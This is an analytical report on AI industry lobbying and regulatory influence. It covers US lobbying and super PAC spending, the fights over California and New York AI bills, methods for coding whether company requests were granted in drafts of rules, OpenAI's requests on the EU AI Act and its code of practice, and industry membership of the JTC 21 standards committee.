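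The second-quarter figures in the table come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Totals for other quarters come from Gold and from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | Second quarter of 2026 | Other quarters |
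|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | $5.8 million (Q3 2025), $7.1 million (Q1 2026), $5.9 million (Q3 2026) |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | $3.6 million (Q3 2025), $2.9 million (Q1 2026) |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | $2 million (Q3 2025) |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $1.6 million (Q1 2026) |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | No federal lobbyists in 2022 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1 million (Q1 2026) |

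Google's apparent jump in spending in the second quarter is probably an artefact. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report relaying the Financial Times, puts Google's total for the first half of 2026 at about $6.5 million, roughly its usual level. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about $3.6 million for the second, well below Issue One's figure of $5.3 million. Issue One may have included other Alphabet businesses that file their own reports.

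POGO's figures don't fit the others either. It attributes about $37 million in federal lobbying to its three companies, roughly half of it from 2026. That implies about $18.5 million for the first three quarters of 2026 and, without the third quarter, about $11 million for the first half. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported $5.75 million for those six months, so Nvidia would have had to spend more than $5 million. Yet Issue One puts Nvidia's spending at $1.25 million for one of the two quarters. POGO may have added the outside firms' income to company totals that already included it, though other explanations are possible. The 61% rise could still be about right if POGO counted both years the same way. But comparing its third-quarter figure with Issue One's second-quarter figures would show a 70% jump in three months, much of which could come from the change of source.

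Totals for "AI lobbying" need even more care. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* calculates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Lobbying filings do not divide money by subject, so any such total depends on how the analyst counts a filing that mentions AI alongside trade and taxes. The $130 million also includes spending by the AI companies' opponents, among them the music industry.

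### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Election spending was much larger. AI super PACs had committed at least $265 million by July 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single, light national standard in place of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

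On the other side, the Public First network backed candidates who favoured AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm in February 2026. By The Intercept's count, the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written an AI safety bill. Bores, who lost in June, told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

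Leading the Future then held back in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million left, and only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In November most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the super PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Public First was not a neutral judge, and election results are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor a bill. Election filings don't show that decision, so investigators should ask legislators and their staff about bills they dropped after the advertisements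 began.

### From SB 1047 to the fight over federal pre-emption

The main US campaigns over frontier AI law began in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported it. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

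The veto gave most of the industry what it wanted, but Newsom had a reason independent of the industry's interests. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Several prominent academics had also opposed the bill. To attribute the veto to lobbying, an investigator would need evidence that Newsom would have signed the bill without the lobbying.

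The next campaign took place in Washington. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Some of the best-funded lobbyists in the country supported the ban, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly against it. On 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

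Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. The new bill relied on disclosure and dropped the vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not formally oppose it, but asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European commitments. Several technology trade associations opposed it. A company can stay silent or sound friendly while its association fights a bill, which makes the company's position harder to establish. The record should therefore list which associations each company belonged to at the time.

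New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, in June 2025. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Leading the Future made Bores its first target that autumn. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, on condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. The final act was more favourable to the companies than the bill the legislature had passed, but it still gave New York a reporting duty and a new office to oversee it. Consistency with California is also a reasonable motive for the changes.

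The federal effort continued in December 2025, when supporters of pre-emption (overriding state law) failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on pre-emption that set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal funds. Birhane and colleagues describe an order of his as "banning" state AI regulation, which overstates what an executive order can do, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate. The advocacy group Tech Oversight lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies pushing for blanket pre-emption. None of these attempts had displaced SB 53 by December 2026, when California was reviewing its threshold.

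The companies that opposed state laws in these campaigns stopped one bill, saw another weakened and failed to stop a third. By December 2026 they had not obtained the federal override that would have ended these state disputes. The companies also disagreed with one another, so the record needs a separate entry for each company on each bill, with the date and source of its position.

### Whether spending predicts outcomes

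Researchers in other fields have tried to measure what lobbying money buys, and their results vary with the kind of decision being lobbied. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) studied American universities seeking grants that Congress writes directly into spending bills. Universities with no senator or representative on an appropriations committee gained close to nothing for each dollar of lobbying, while those with a senator on the Senate committee gained $11 to $17 and those with a representative on the House committee gained $20 to $36.

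A much larger figure comes from a study of a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a reduced tax rate. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) calculated that companies that had lobbied for the tax break saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That figure counts the entire saving as a return on lobbying, but companies that had not lobbied could also use the tax break, and Congress might have passed it with less lobbying.

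*Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (Deniz Igan and Prachi Mishra, 2014) examined the financial industry's federal lobbying between 1999 and 2006. The more the industry spent, the more likely legislators were to switch their positions in favour of deregulation. This finding is closer to the question about AI because it concerns changes in position, not only votes that went the industry's way. But it is a correlation, and lobbyists may have concentrated on legislators who were already wavering.

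Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) reached a more sceptical result in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They followed 98 Washington lobbying issues for up to four years and found that the side with more money did not reliably win. On most issues policy did not change, which favoured its defenders, and wealthy groups often had poorer allies or wealthy opponents.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Lobbying seems to work best where a company wants something narrow, such as a grant or a tax provision, that a friendly legislator can deliver without much attention. It predicts the result less reliably when organised sides fight in the open, as they did over the state-law ban that went to a 99–1 vote. A definition of "frontier model" or an exemption from incident reporting is closer to a grant or a tax provision, so an investigator with limited time should probably look at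 such details before the votes that made headlines.

### When more spending means more danger to the company

Companies lobby hardest when they have something to lose. Axios reported that Anthropic's federal lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 344% higher than a year earlier, during a dispute with the Pentagon. The Washington Examiner made the same connection in its headline, *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The company plainly did not control the government when it spent this money.

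POGO quotes one critic of the industry, Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that companies are spending historic amounts because Americans "are demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation." This explanation is plausible, since Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. Lobbyists and political experts cited by Digi.no also thought that the companies were facing more fights and building a permanent presence in Washington, as any growing industry does. Steinhauser also says that all the money is on the side of no regulation, but the contributions to Public First contradict that.

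A company that has already won over its regulator has little reason to keep paying for lobbying, so its spending could stay flat or fall after capture. Low spending is therefore little reassurance. Rising spending is also a weak warning sign, because it is likely with or without capture.

Spending figures can be more informative when compared with the timing of legislation. If a company's spending rises when a bill appears and falls when the bill dies, the company was probably responding to the threat of that bill. If spending stays high after the threat has passed, and the filings begin to name an agency that is drafting definitions or test methods, the investigator should find out what the company asked that agency for. Comparing companies also shows that spending totals alone don't reveal which side a company is on. Anthropic and OpenAI both set spending records in the first half of 2026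 while they were on opposite sides of the argument over state laws.

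## Tracing company requests into the text of rules

Comparing successive drafts of a rule can show what a company may have gained from the lobbying expenses it reported. An investigator lists every change the company asked officials to make and checks each request against the next draft. This can take weeks for a long rule, but it can produce a record of dated requests and earlier drafts, which spending figures don't provide.

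### How to trace a request

The investigator begins by collecting every version of the rule, from the earliest leaked draft to any amendments made after it took effect. The investigator also collects every submission about the rule, including those from governments, universities and civil society groups, because a change that ten other groups also wanted is weak evidence of one company's influence. US agencies post most formal comments online. Elsewhere the investigator may have to file freedom-of-information requests, and should keep a list of the documents that officials refused to release.

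The next step is to split each submission into requests, each for one change to one provision. A letter asking for shorter tests and for the right to choose the evaluator contains two requests. If a trade association and five of its members send the same paragraph, that counts as one request with six signatories.

A coder then compares each request with the baseline and marks it as weakening the rule, strengthening it or neither. The coder does not see who made the request, because someone who knows it came from a company may assume it weakens the rule. Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules, as Anthropic did over California's computing threshold.

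Finally, the coder compares the drafts and marks each request as granted, partly granted, refused, or overtaken because the provision disappeared. Most of the difficult cases involve small edits. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), a study of US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, settled such cases by asking whether a regulated company would have to behave differently under the new wording. Working separately with written instructions, the two researchers disagreed on only 6 of 150 provisions. Software that measured the similarity of the two texts did barely better than chance at telling editorial changes from substantive ones. Replacing "must" with "may", for example, removes a duty but leaves the sentence almost identical.

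### An invented example

Suppose a legislature publishes a draft law requiring outside testing of AI models. Companies make 20 separate requests and civil society groups make 30. Eight of these requests come from both sides, such as one for a standard form for reporting test results.

| Who made the request | Requests | Granted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, in total | 20 | 12 | 60% |
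| Civil society, in total | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Both sides | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Companies only | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Civil society only | 22 | 2 | 9% |

Companies did twice as well in the totals, but seven of their twelve successes were changes that civil society also wanted, so those seven don't show whom the legislature favoured. On the contested requests, companies succeeded in 5 cases out of 12 and civil society in 2 out of 22, so the companies' rate was more than four times as high. Luck is a poor explanation, because if officials had picked the seven winners at random from those 34 requests, companies would have got five or more about 4% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher, since requests in the same letter tend to succeed or fail together.

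Even this gap does not prove capture, because the two sides may have asked for different kinds of things. Perhaps four of the companies' five successes corrected unclear definitions, while civil society asked for new duties. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of economically important US rules, found that agencies changed something on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of policy. US procedure may also favour deletions. An agency that adds something substantial to its proposal may have to publish it again and take another round of comments, whereas removing a requirement is less likely to surprise anyone.

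The companies may also have been right to ask for a change, for example if the draft demanded a test that no laboratory could run. Or officials may have made the draft stricter than they intended the rule to be, so that they had something to concede. A simple count also gives every request equal weight. If the companies' fifth success let each developer choose its own evaluator, that one change could matter more than everything else in the table. The investigator should therefore compare each granted request with the baseline, and look most closely at those that took the rule outside the acceptable range.

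A low success rate would not show that the companies lacked influence either, because they might have already persuaded officials to write a weak first draft, which would have left them little to ask for.

### What studies of rulemaking have found

US researchers have used versions of this method for about twenty years, mostly on environmental and transport rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence grew as the business share of comments increased.

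*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), the most detailed study of a single programme, followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from start to finish. Industry submitted 81% of the formal comments. Public-interest groups submitted 4% and took part in fewer than half the rules. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and the agency made changes on 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the comments in favour of weakening a rule and more than half of those in favour of strengthening one.

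The exact percentages are unreliable. The agency's summaries rarely named the commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change and public-interest groups for every strengthening one. They could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. Their student coders also disagreed often, with a reliability score as low as 0.36 on one measure, well below the 0.75 the researchers wanted. The direction of the finding is still probably right, because the number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments.

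Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers a much larger set of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) reports that Love found about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so to build a record that would hold up in court. An investigator should therefore look only at the rule and ignore how respectfully an agency discusses a company's comment.

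Fan and Yao's results suggest that a change a company requested might have happened anyway. Fan and Yao broke 29 EPA rulemakings into 12,243 proposed duties and used a language model to match comments to them. Commenters addressed only 684 of the duties. The agency revised 69% of those that attracted five or more commenters, but it also revised 51.5% of the rest, and within any one rulemaking the difference was too uncertain to rely on. Duties that commenters opposed changed about as often as duties they supported. The model may have missed some matches, but most revisions apparently had other causes, such as White House review, lawsuits or staff changing their minds. Before crediting a company with a change, an investigator should find out how often comparable provisions changed when nobody had asked.

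These studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Yackee and Yackee looked at the final outcome of whole rules, while Fan and Yao looked at individual duties and did not test whether each changed as a commenter had requested. None compared the rules with a baseline, so they can show influence but not capture.

### Influence outside the comment period

By the time an agency publishes a proposal and receives formal comments, it has usually been talking to companies for months or years. For the air-pollution rules, the EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outside groups per rule before publishing its proposal. About 170 of these were with industry, and half of those were connected with the agency's own requests for information. Public-interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts per rule. The EPA had no legal duty to log these contacts, so the real number may be higher.

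One company official described spending about nine months writing a complete regulation, with a preamble and technical data, before the agency had begun its own process. The document was 300 pages long and, by this account, had "a tremendous impact". Comparing the proposed and final rules would not have revealed this influence, because the company's ideas were already in the proposal.

Lobbying also continues after the comment period. Drafts of major US rules go to a White House office for review, and lobbyists can meet its staff. According to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, a study by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee found that more lobbying at this stage led to larger changes, and that the process tended to favour businesses seeking weaker rules. Rules can also change after final publication. The EPA later revised 63 of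 the 90 air-pollution rules, about five times each on average and usually without inviting comments. An investigator who stops at the final rule could therefore miss an exemption granted a year later.

### What companies tell US regulators about AI

If companies were capturing AI regulators through information, one might expect them to fill public dockets with technical studies. Tran and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They gathered 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies, mostly through the Federal Register, and included only those that had led to some government response. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. After the team removed mass mailings, files under two pages and supplementary attachments, 2,664 remained, of which 709 came from businesses. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

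Business comments cited fewer sources than comments of the same length from any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments from trade associations and coalitions cited 1.7 times as many, those from government bodies 2.2 times, civil society 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, and the difference was greatest for research articles, with universities citing about eight times as many.

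Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of the 779 commenters they examined, 38 produced 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. They treat this comparison as a lead for further study.

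The results are evidence against the specific claim that companies win by overwhelming regulators with research in the public record. They are weaker evidence against information capture in general, partly because of the study's design. Wagner's original account was about volume, and a comparison at equal length removes much of the effect of volume. The team also left out appendices and attached reports, which was sensible because it wanted to study what commenters chose to cite, but those files could well contain an overload of technical material.

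Counting citations also misses the information that makes frontier AI companies so useful to regulators. A developer describing its own unpublished test results has nothing to cite, and the count can't show whether it left out unfavourable ones. If the best-informed party submits a thin comment, it may be supplying information selectively, or its policy team may be busy. Companies may also leave legal and technical argument to their associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

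Tran and colleagues say they cannot tell what regulators did with any of this, because many of the dockets had not yet led to a regulation whose text they could examine. They also did not study private meetings, which the EPA's records suggest may matter more than comments. To test whether those meetings had influence, an investigator would need calendars, meeting notes and the documents that companies handed over, and would then look for wording that appears in a proposal but in no public submission.

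### OpenAI's requests on the AI Act

The EU's AI Act offers a rare chance to trace a company's requests into the text of a law, because the company's private requests and some of the meeting records became public. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024). During 2022, the Council, which represents national governments, and members of the European Parliament drafted ways to cover it. Some of these drafts could have put systems like GPT-3 in the Act's "high-risk" class, which carries duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

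Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The Commission recorded their concern that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent officials its seven-page *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which named the provisions the company disliked and proposed new wording for several. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published the paper in TIME and compared it with the text Parliament approved in June 2023.

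| What OpenAI asked for | Likely coding | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk class if the provider bans high-risk uses, checks for misuse and acts on what it finds | Weakening, but arguable | Mostly granted by another route: a separate category with fewer duties |
| Drop a clause covering systems whose output people could mistake for human or authentic | Weakening | Granted |
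| Let providers make safety updates without a new conformity assessment | Arguable | No result reported |
| Narrow the education and employment categories to uses that materially affect people's opportunities | Weakening | Mostly granted |
| Add newly discovered high-risk uses to the list quickly | Strengthening | No result reported |

The coding of arguable entries depends heavily on the baseline. The Council's draft cancelled the exemption for any provider with "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse its system. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. This is a fair point about incentives, and a coder who accepted it might call the request neutral. Similarly, requiring a new assessment before a company can fix a dangerous fault may leave the fault in place for longer, but exempting "safety" updates could let through changes that nobody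 outside the company had checked.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME. The company replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed substantially since then. Neither statement shows whether the paper caused the changes.

Several other influences could explain the changes to these provisions. Microsoft and Google had been making the same argument, that the duties should fall on whoever puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. In October 2022 the US government sent its own objections, reproduced in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). The government called the proposed duties very burdensome and in some cases impossible, since suppliers may not know how customers use their systems. In November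 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). That could have led them to rewrite the provisions regardless of what anyone had requested in September.

The requests that legislators refused matter as much as those they granted. In the same month as OpenAI's paper, the software association BSA and other industry groups asked legislators to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act altogether (BSA, *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, 2022). Legislators did not agree, and the law as published in July 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models. In the terms of *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, the granted and refused requests together look like influence without control.

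Whether the EU AI Act became weaker or stricter for companies like OpenAI also depends on which earlier text it is compared with. It is weaker than the strictest drafts of 2022 but stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, so a critic and a company could each pick the comparison that suited them.

Parliament's text could also still change, because Parliament had to agree the law with the Council. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how large technology companies, supported by major member states, used privileged access to senior policymakers in those final talks to resist rules on foundation models. Before attributing the result to the companies alone, an investigator would have to account for what those governments wanted for their own reasons.

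### Drafts of the code of practice

The AI Act left much of the detail for general-purpose models to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and drew on comments from about 1,000 participants. They published three drafts, the last in March 2025, and the final code in July, about two months late. Because the drafts are public, anyone can trace what changed.

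A good place to look for the effect of company requests is the list of systemic risks that developers must always assess. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts listed violations of fundamental rights among these risks. The third draft moved them to a secondary list, which developers need to consider only if they find such a risk. The final code's core list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyber attacks, and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. The move weakened the code if the baseline for comparison includes fundamental rights.

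The drafters argued that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot foresee, so the companies building products on it should be responsible for effects on rights. Microsoft and Google had argued something very similar about the Act itself. The drafters may have adopted the industry's view, or they may have reached a sensible conclusion that the industry had reached first. A submission making this argument about the risk list, dated between the second and third drafts, would help show that the companies' lobbying had an effect, especially if the drafters had previously rejected the argument.

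Such submissions are harder to find than the drafts. Participants commented on the third draft through a survey that the chairs shared with them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* revealed a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Germany's lobby register contains another paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". These papers show that at least some lobbyists strongly opposed the second draft, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many of the hundreds of other participants wanted the same changes.

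Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access to the drafters near the end of the drafting, when those companies were pressing for a weaker code. Officials denied that industry pressure had weakened it, the newspaper Dawn reported in July. The Commission described the third draft as having a "more streamlined structure with refined commitments and measures". Streamlining can remove repetition or duties, and only a clause-by-clause comparison can show which happened.

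Here too, others besides companies applied pressure. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), a Euronews article, reports that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The Commission may have given way to Washington over trade or security while appearing to give way to Meta. If the companies had asked Washington to write, their influence was indirect, and the investigator would need American records to find it.

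### The amendment of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package. It said that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late, and that simpler rules would help European businesses compete. Parliament adopted the amendment in June 2026. The deadline for most high-risk systems moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, and others now have until August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

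The duties of frontier AI companies changed much less. The AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models kept its original start date of 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The delay mainly helps businesses that make or use AI for purposes such as recruitment. In July 2025, executives of more than forty European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk and the general-purpose duties. A coder would mark the high-risk half as partly granted and the general-purpose half as refused.

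Some of the changes tightened the law. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a November 2026 overview by the policy scholar Philip Haynes, lists simpler duties for smaller organisations, but also wider restrictions on AI that produces non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself time. Her complaint is evidence that industry did not win outright, since the duties that businesses most disliked were still in the law.

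Delay can still benefit companies. A business that must comply in December 2027 instead of August 2026 saves 16 months of compliance costs and has more time to ask for another change. A single postponement with a plausible reason isn't enough to suggest corrosive capture, as repeated postponements would, but the reason needs checking. The Commission's explanation holds if the standards were late because the work was hard. If companies with seats on the committees slowed the work down, the industry would have helped create the grounds for its own extension. Evidence of that would be in the committees' records, not in the submissions on the amendment.

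## Counting who writes the technical standards

The EU postponed the high-risk rules on the grounds that the standards supporting them were late. Those standards are the job of JTC 21, a committee that CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC set up in 2021. The Commission later asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that turn the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems into technical detail. Frontier models fall mainly under the code of practice, but several companies that build them have staff on JTC 21. An investigator who wants to know whether companies weakened or slowed the standards has to work out who wrote them, and JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members.

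### How a draft gains legal force

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission lists the standards it wants, with requirements and a timetable. According to training slides from CEN and CENELEC (2026), the Commission cannot cite a standard in the EU's Official Journal without a request, and a standard has no legal force under the Act until the Commission cites it there.

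A working group of experts then writes a draft. National standards bodies such as Germany's DIN appoint the experts, but inside the group they speak only for themselves and their employers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The group works by consensus, which usually means more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. When the draft is ready it goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment at this stage, even without belonging to the national body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

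After the group has dealt with the comments, the national bodies vote. Each body first settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. European groups representing workers, consumers, small businesses and the environment may take part in the drafting but have no vote. At a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event, ETUC described its formal right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth". ETUC could influence the vote only through the national bodies, and it did not have enough experts to send one to each of the 34.

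Finally, Commission officials check the standard against the Act and decide whether to cite it. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat a company that follows the standard as complying with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to demonstrate compliance itself, so most will probably follow the standard. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after citation.

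In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its enquiry, and to leave comments for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that some of the organisations' own drafters thought the faster process would seriously harm standardisation. The first standard seems to have gone to a vote anyway, since the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a formal approval vote closing on 11 June 2026.

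### What to count

| Step | What to count | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Who supplied the starting text | Everyone else has to argue for changes to it |
| Working group | Seats by employer and, for consultants, by client | One company may hold seats through several countries |
| Meetings | Attendance, chairs, convenors and editors | Many members rarely take part |
| Drafting and enquiry | Proposed changes by author, both accepted and rejected | Accepted text alone hides how much each side tried to change |
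| Vote | Membership of each mirror committee and its head of delegation | These committees decide how each country votes |

Committee seats are the easiest measure of influence to count and probably the least informative. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, which makes the eventual standard easy for that company to follow. The convenors who run working groups also judge when members have reached consensus.

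The dispute over quality management shows how much influence an editor can have and where it can end. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published by ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, and was also JTC 21's editor for the matching European standard. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the international text. But that text defined risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said nobody had challenged the definition at ISO until JTC 21 considered it for use under a law.

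The Commission ruled the text unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to decide what to keep. Counting seats would not have shown that the editor's role gave one company's preferred text an early advantage, or that an outside reviewer with legal authority could still reject it.

International committees should be counted separately because European standards often copy their work. ETUC reported that most of the 11 AI documents CEN and CENELEC had published by mid-2025 came from ISO and the IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found editors' names for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of the editors worked for companies. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the international AI committee. Civil society groups with a place at JTC 21 have no automatic right to join the international committee, and many could not afford to follow both.

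Companies do not hold all the important posts in Europe. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the JTC 21 group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The group working on data and bias has an academic convenor, James Davenport. An independent convenor still depends on whoever has time to write. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport asks readers to join the group or send him suggestions because it needs more input on the governance of datasets.

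### An invented committee

Suppose a standards committee has 40 experts. AI companies employ 14 of them. Five are consultants who have AI companies as clients, and three are consultants who don't. Six work for hospitals, banks and other businesses that buy AI, and the other 12 are academics, officials and members of civil society groups.

| Who counts as industry | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
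| Employees of AI companies | 14 | 35% |
| The above and consultants with AI companies as clients | 19 | 47.5% |
| The above and all other consultants | 22 | 55% |
| The above and employees of businesses that buy AI | 28 | 70% |

A company could truthfully say that the AI industry holds about a third of the seats, and a campaigner that industry and consultants hold a majority. The best figure for assessing AI companies' influence is 47.5%, but calculating it requires knowing who the consultants' clients are. If the consultants won't name them, the investigator should report a range of 35% to 55%. The 70% figure is unsuitable for this purpose because it includes organizations that buy AI, such as hospitals, which may want a stricter standard than the companies selling it.

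Suppose the experts proposed 120 changes to the draft and the committee accepted 60. Employees of AI companies held 35% of the seats and wrote 66 of the proposals and 33 of the accepted changes, or 55% of each. The committee accepted half of their proposals and half of everyone else's, so the 55% is not evidence of favouritism. It exceeds their share of seats because their experts proposed, on average, more than twice as many changes each as the others did. Changing the voting rules would not help here, but giving the other experts more time to write might.

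### The disputed membership of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory faced the same problem of definition when it studied a real committee, JTC 21. It searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they worked on the committee and found 143. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the group, and Amazon had two. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter (about 13 people) worked for American ones.

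Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its count has gaps. Consultants looking for clients may well advertise their membership more than civil servants do, though the group saw no reason to expect such differences between kinds of expert. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts above 200. If the number was exactly 200 and included everyone the group found, the count is missing 57 people, and companies and consultancies together could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the experts.

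In that response the Commission agreed that industry was still the majority. In February 2026 it answered questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. This time it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The questionnaire found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

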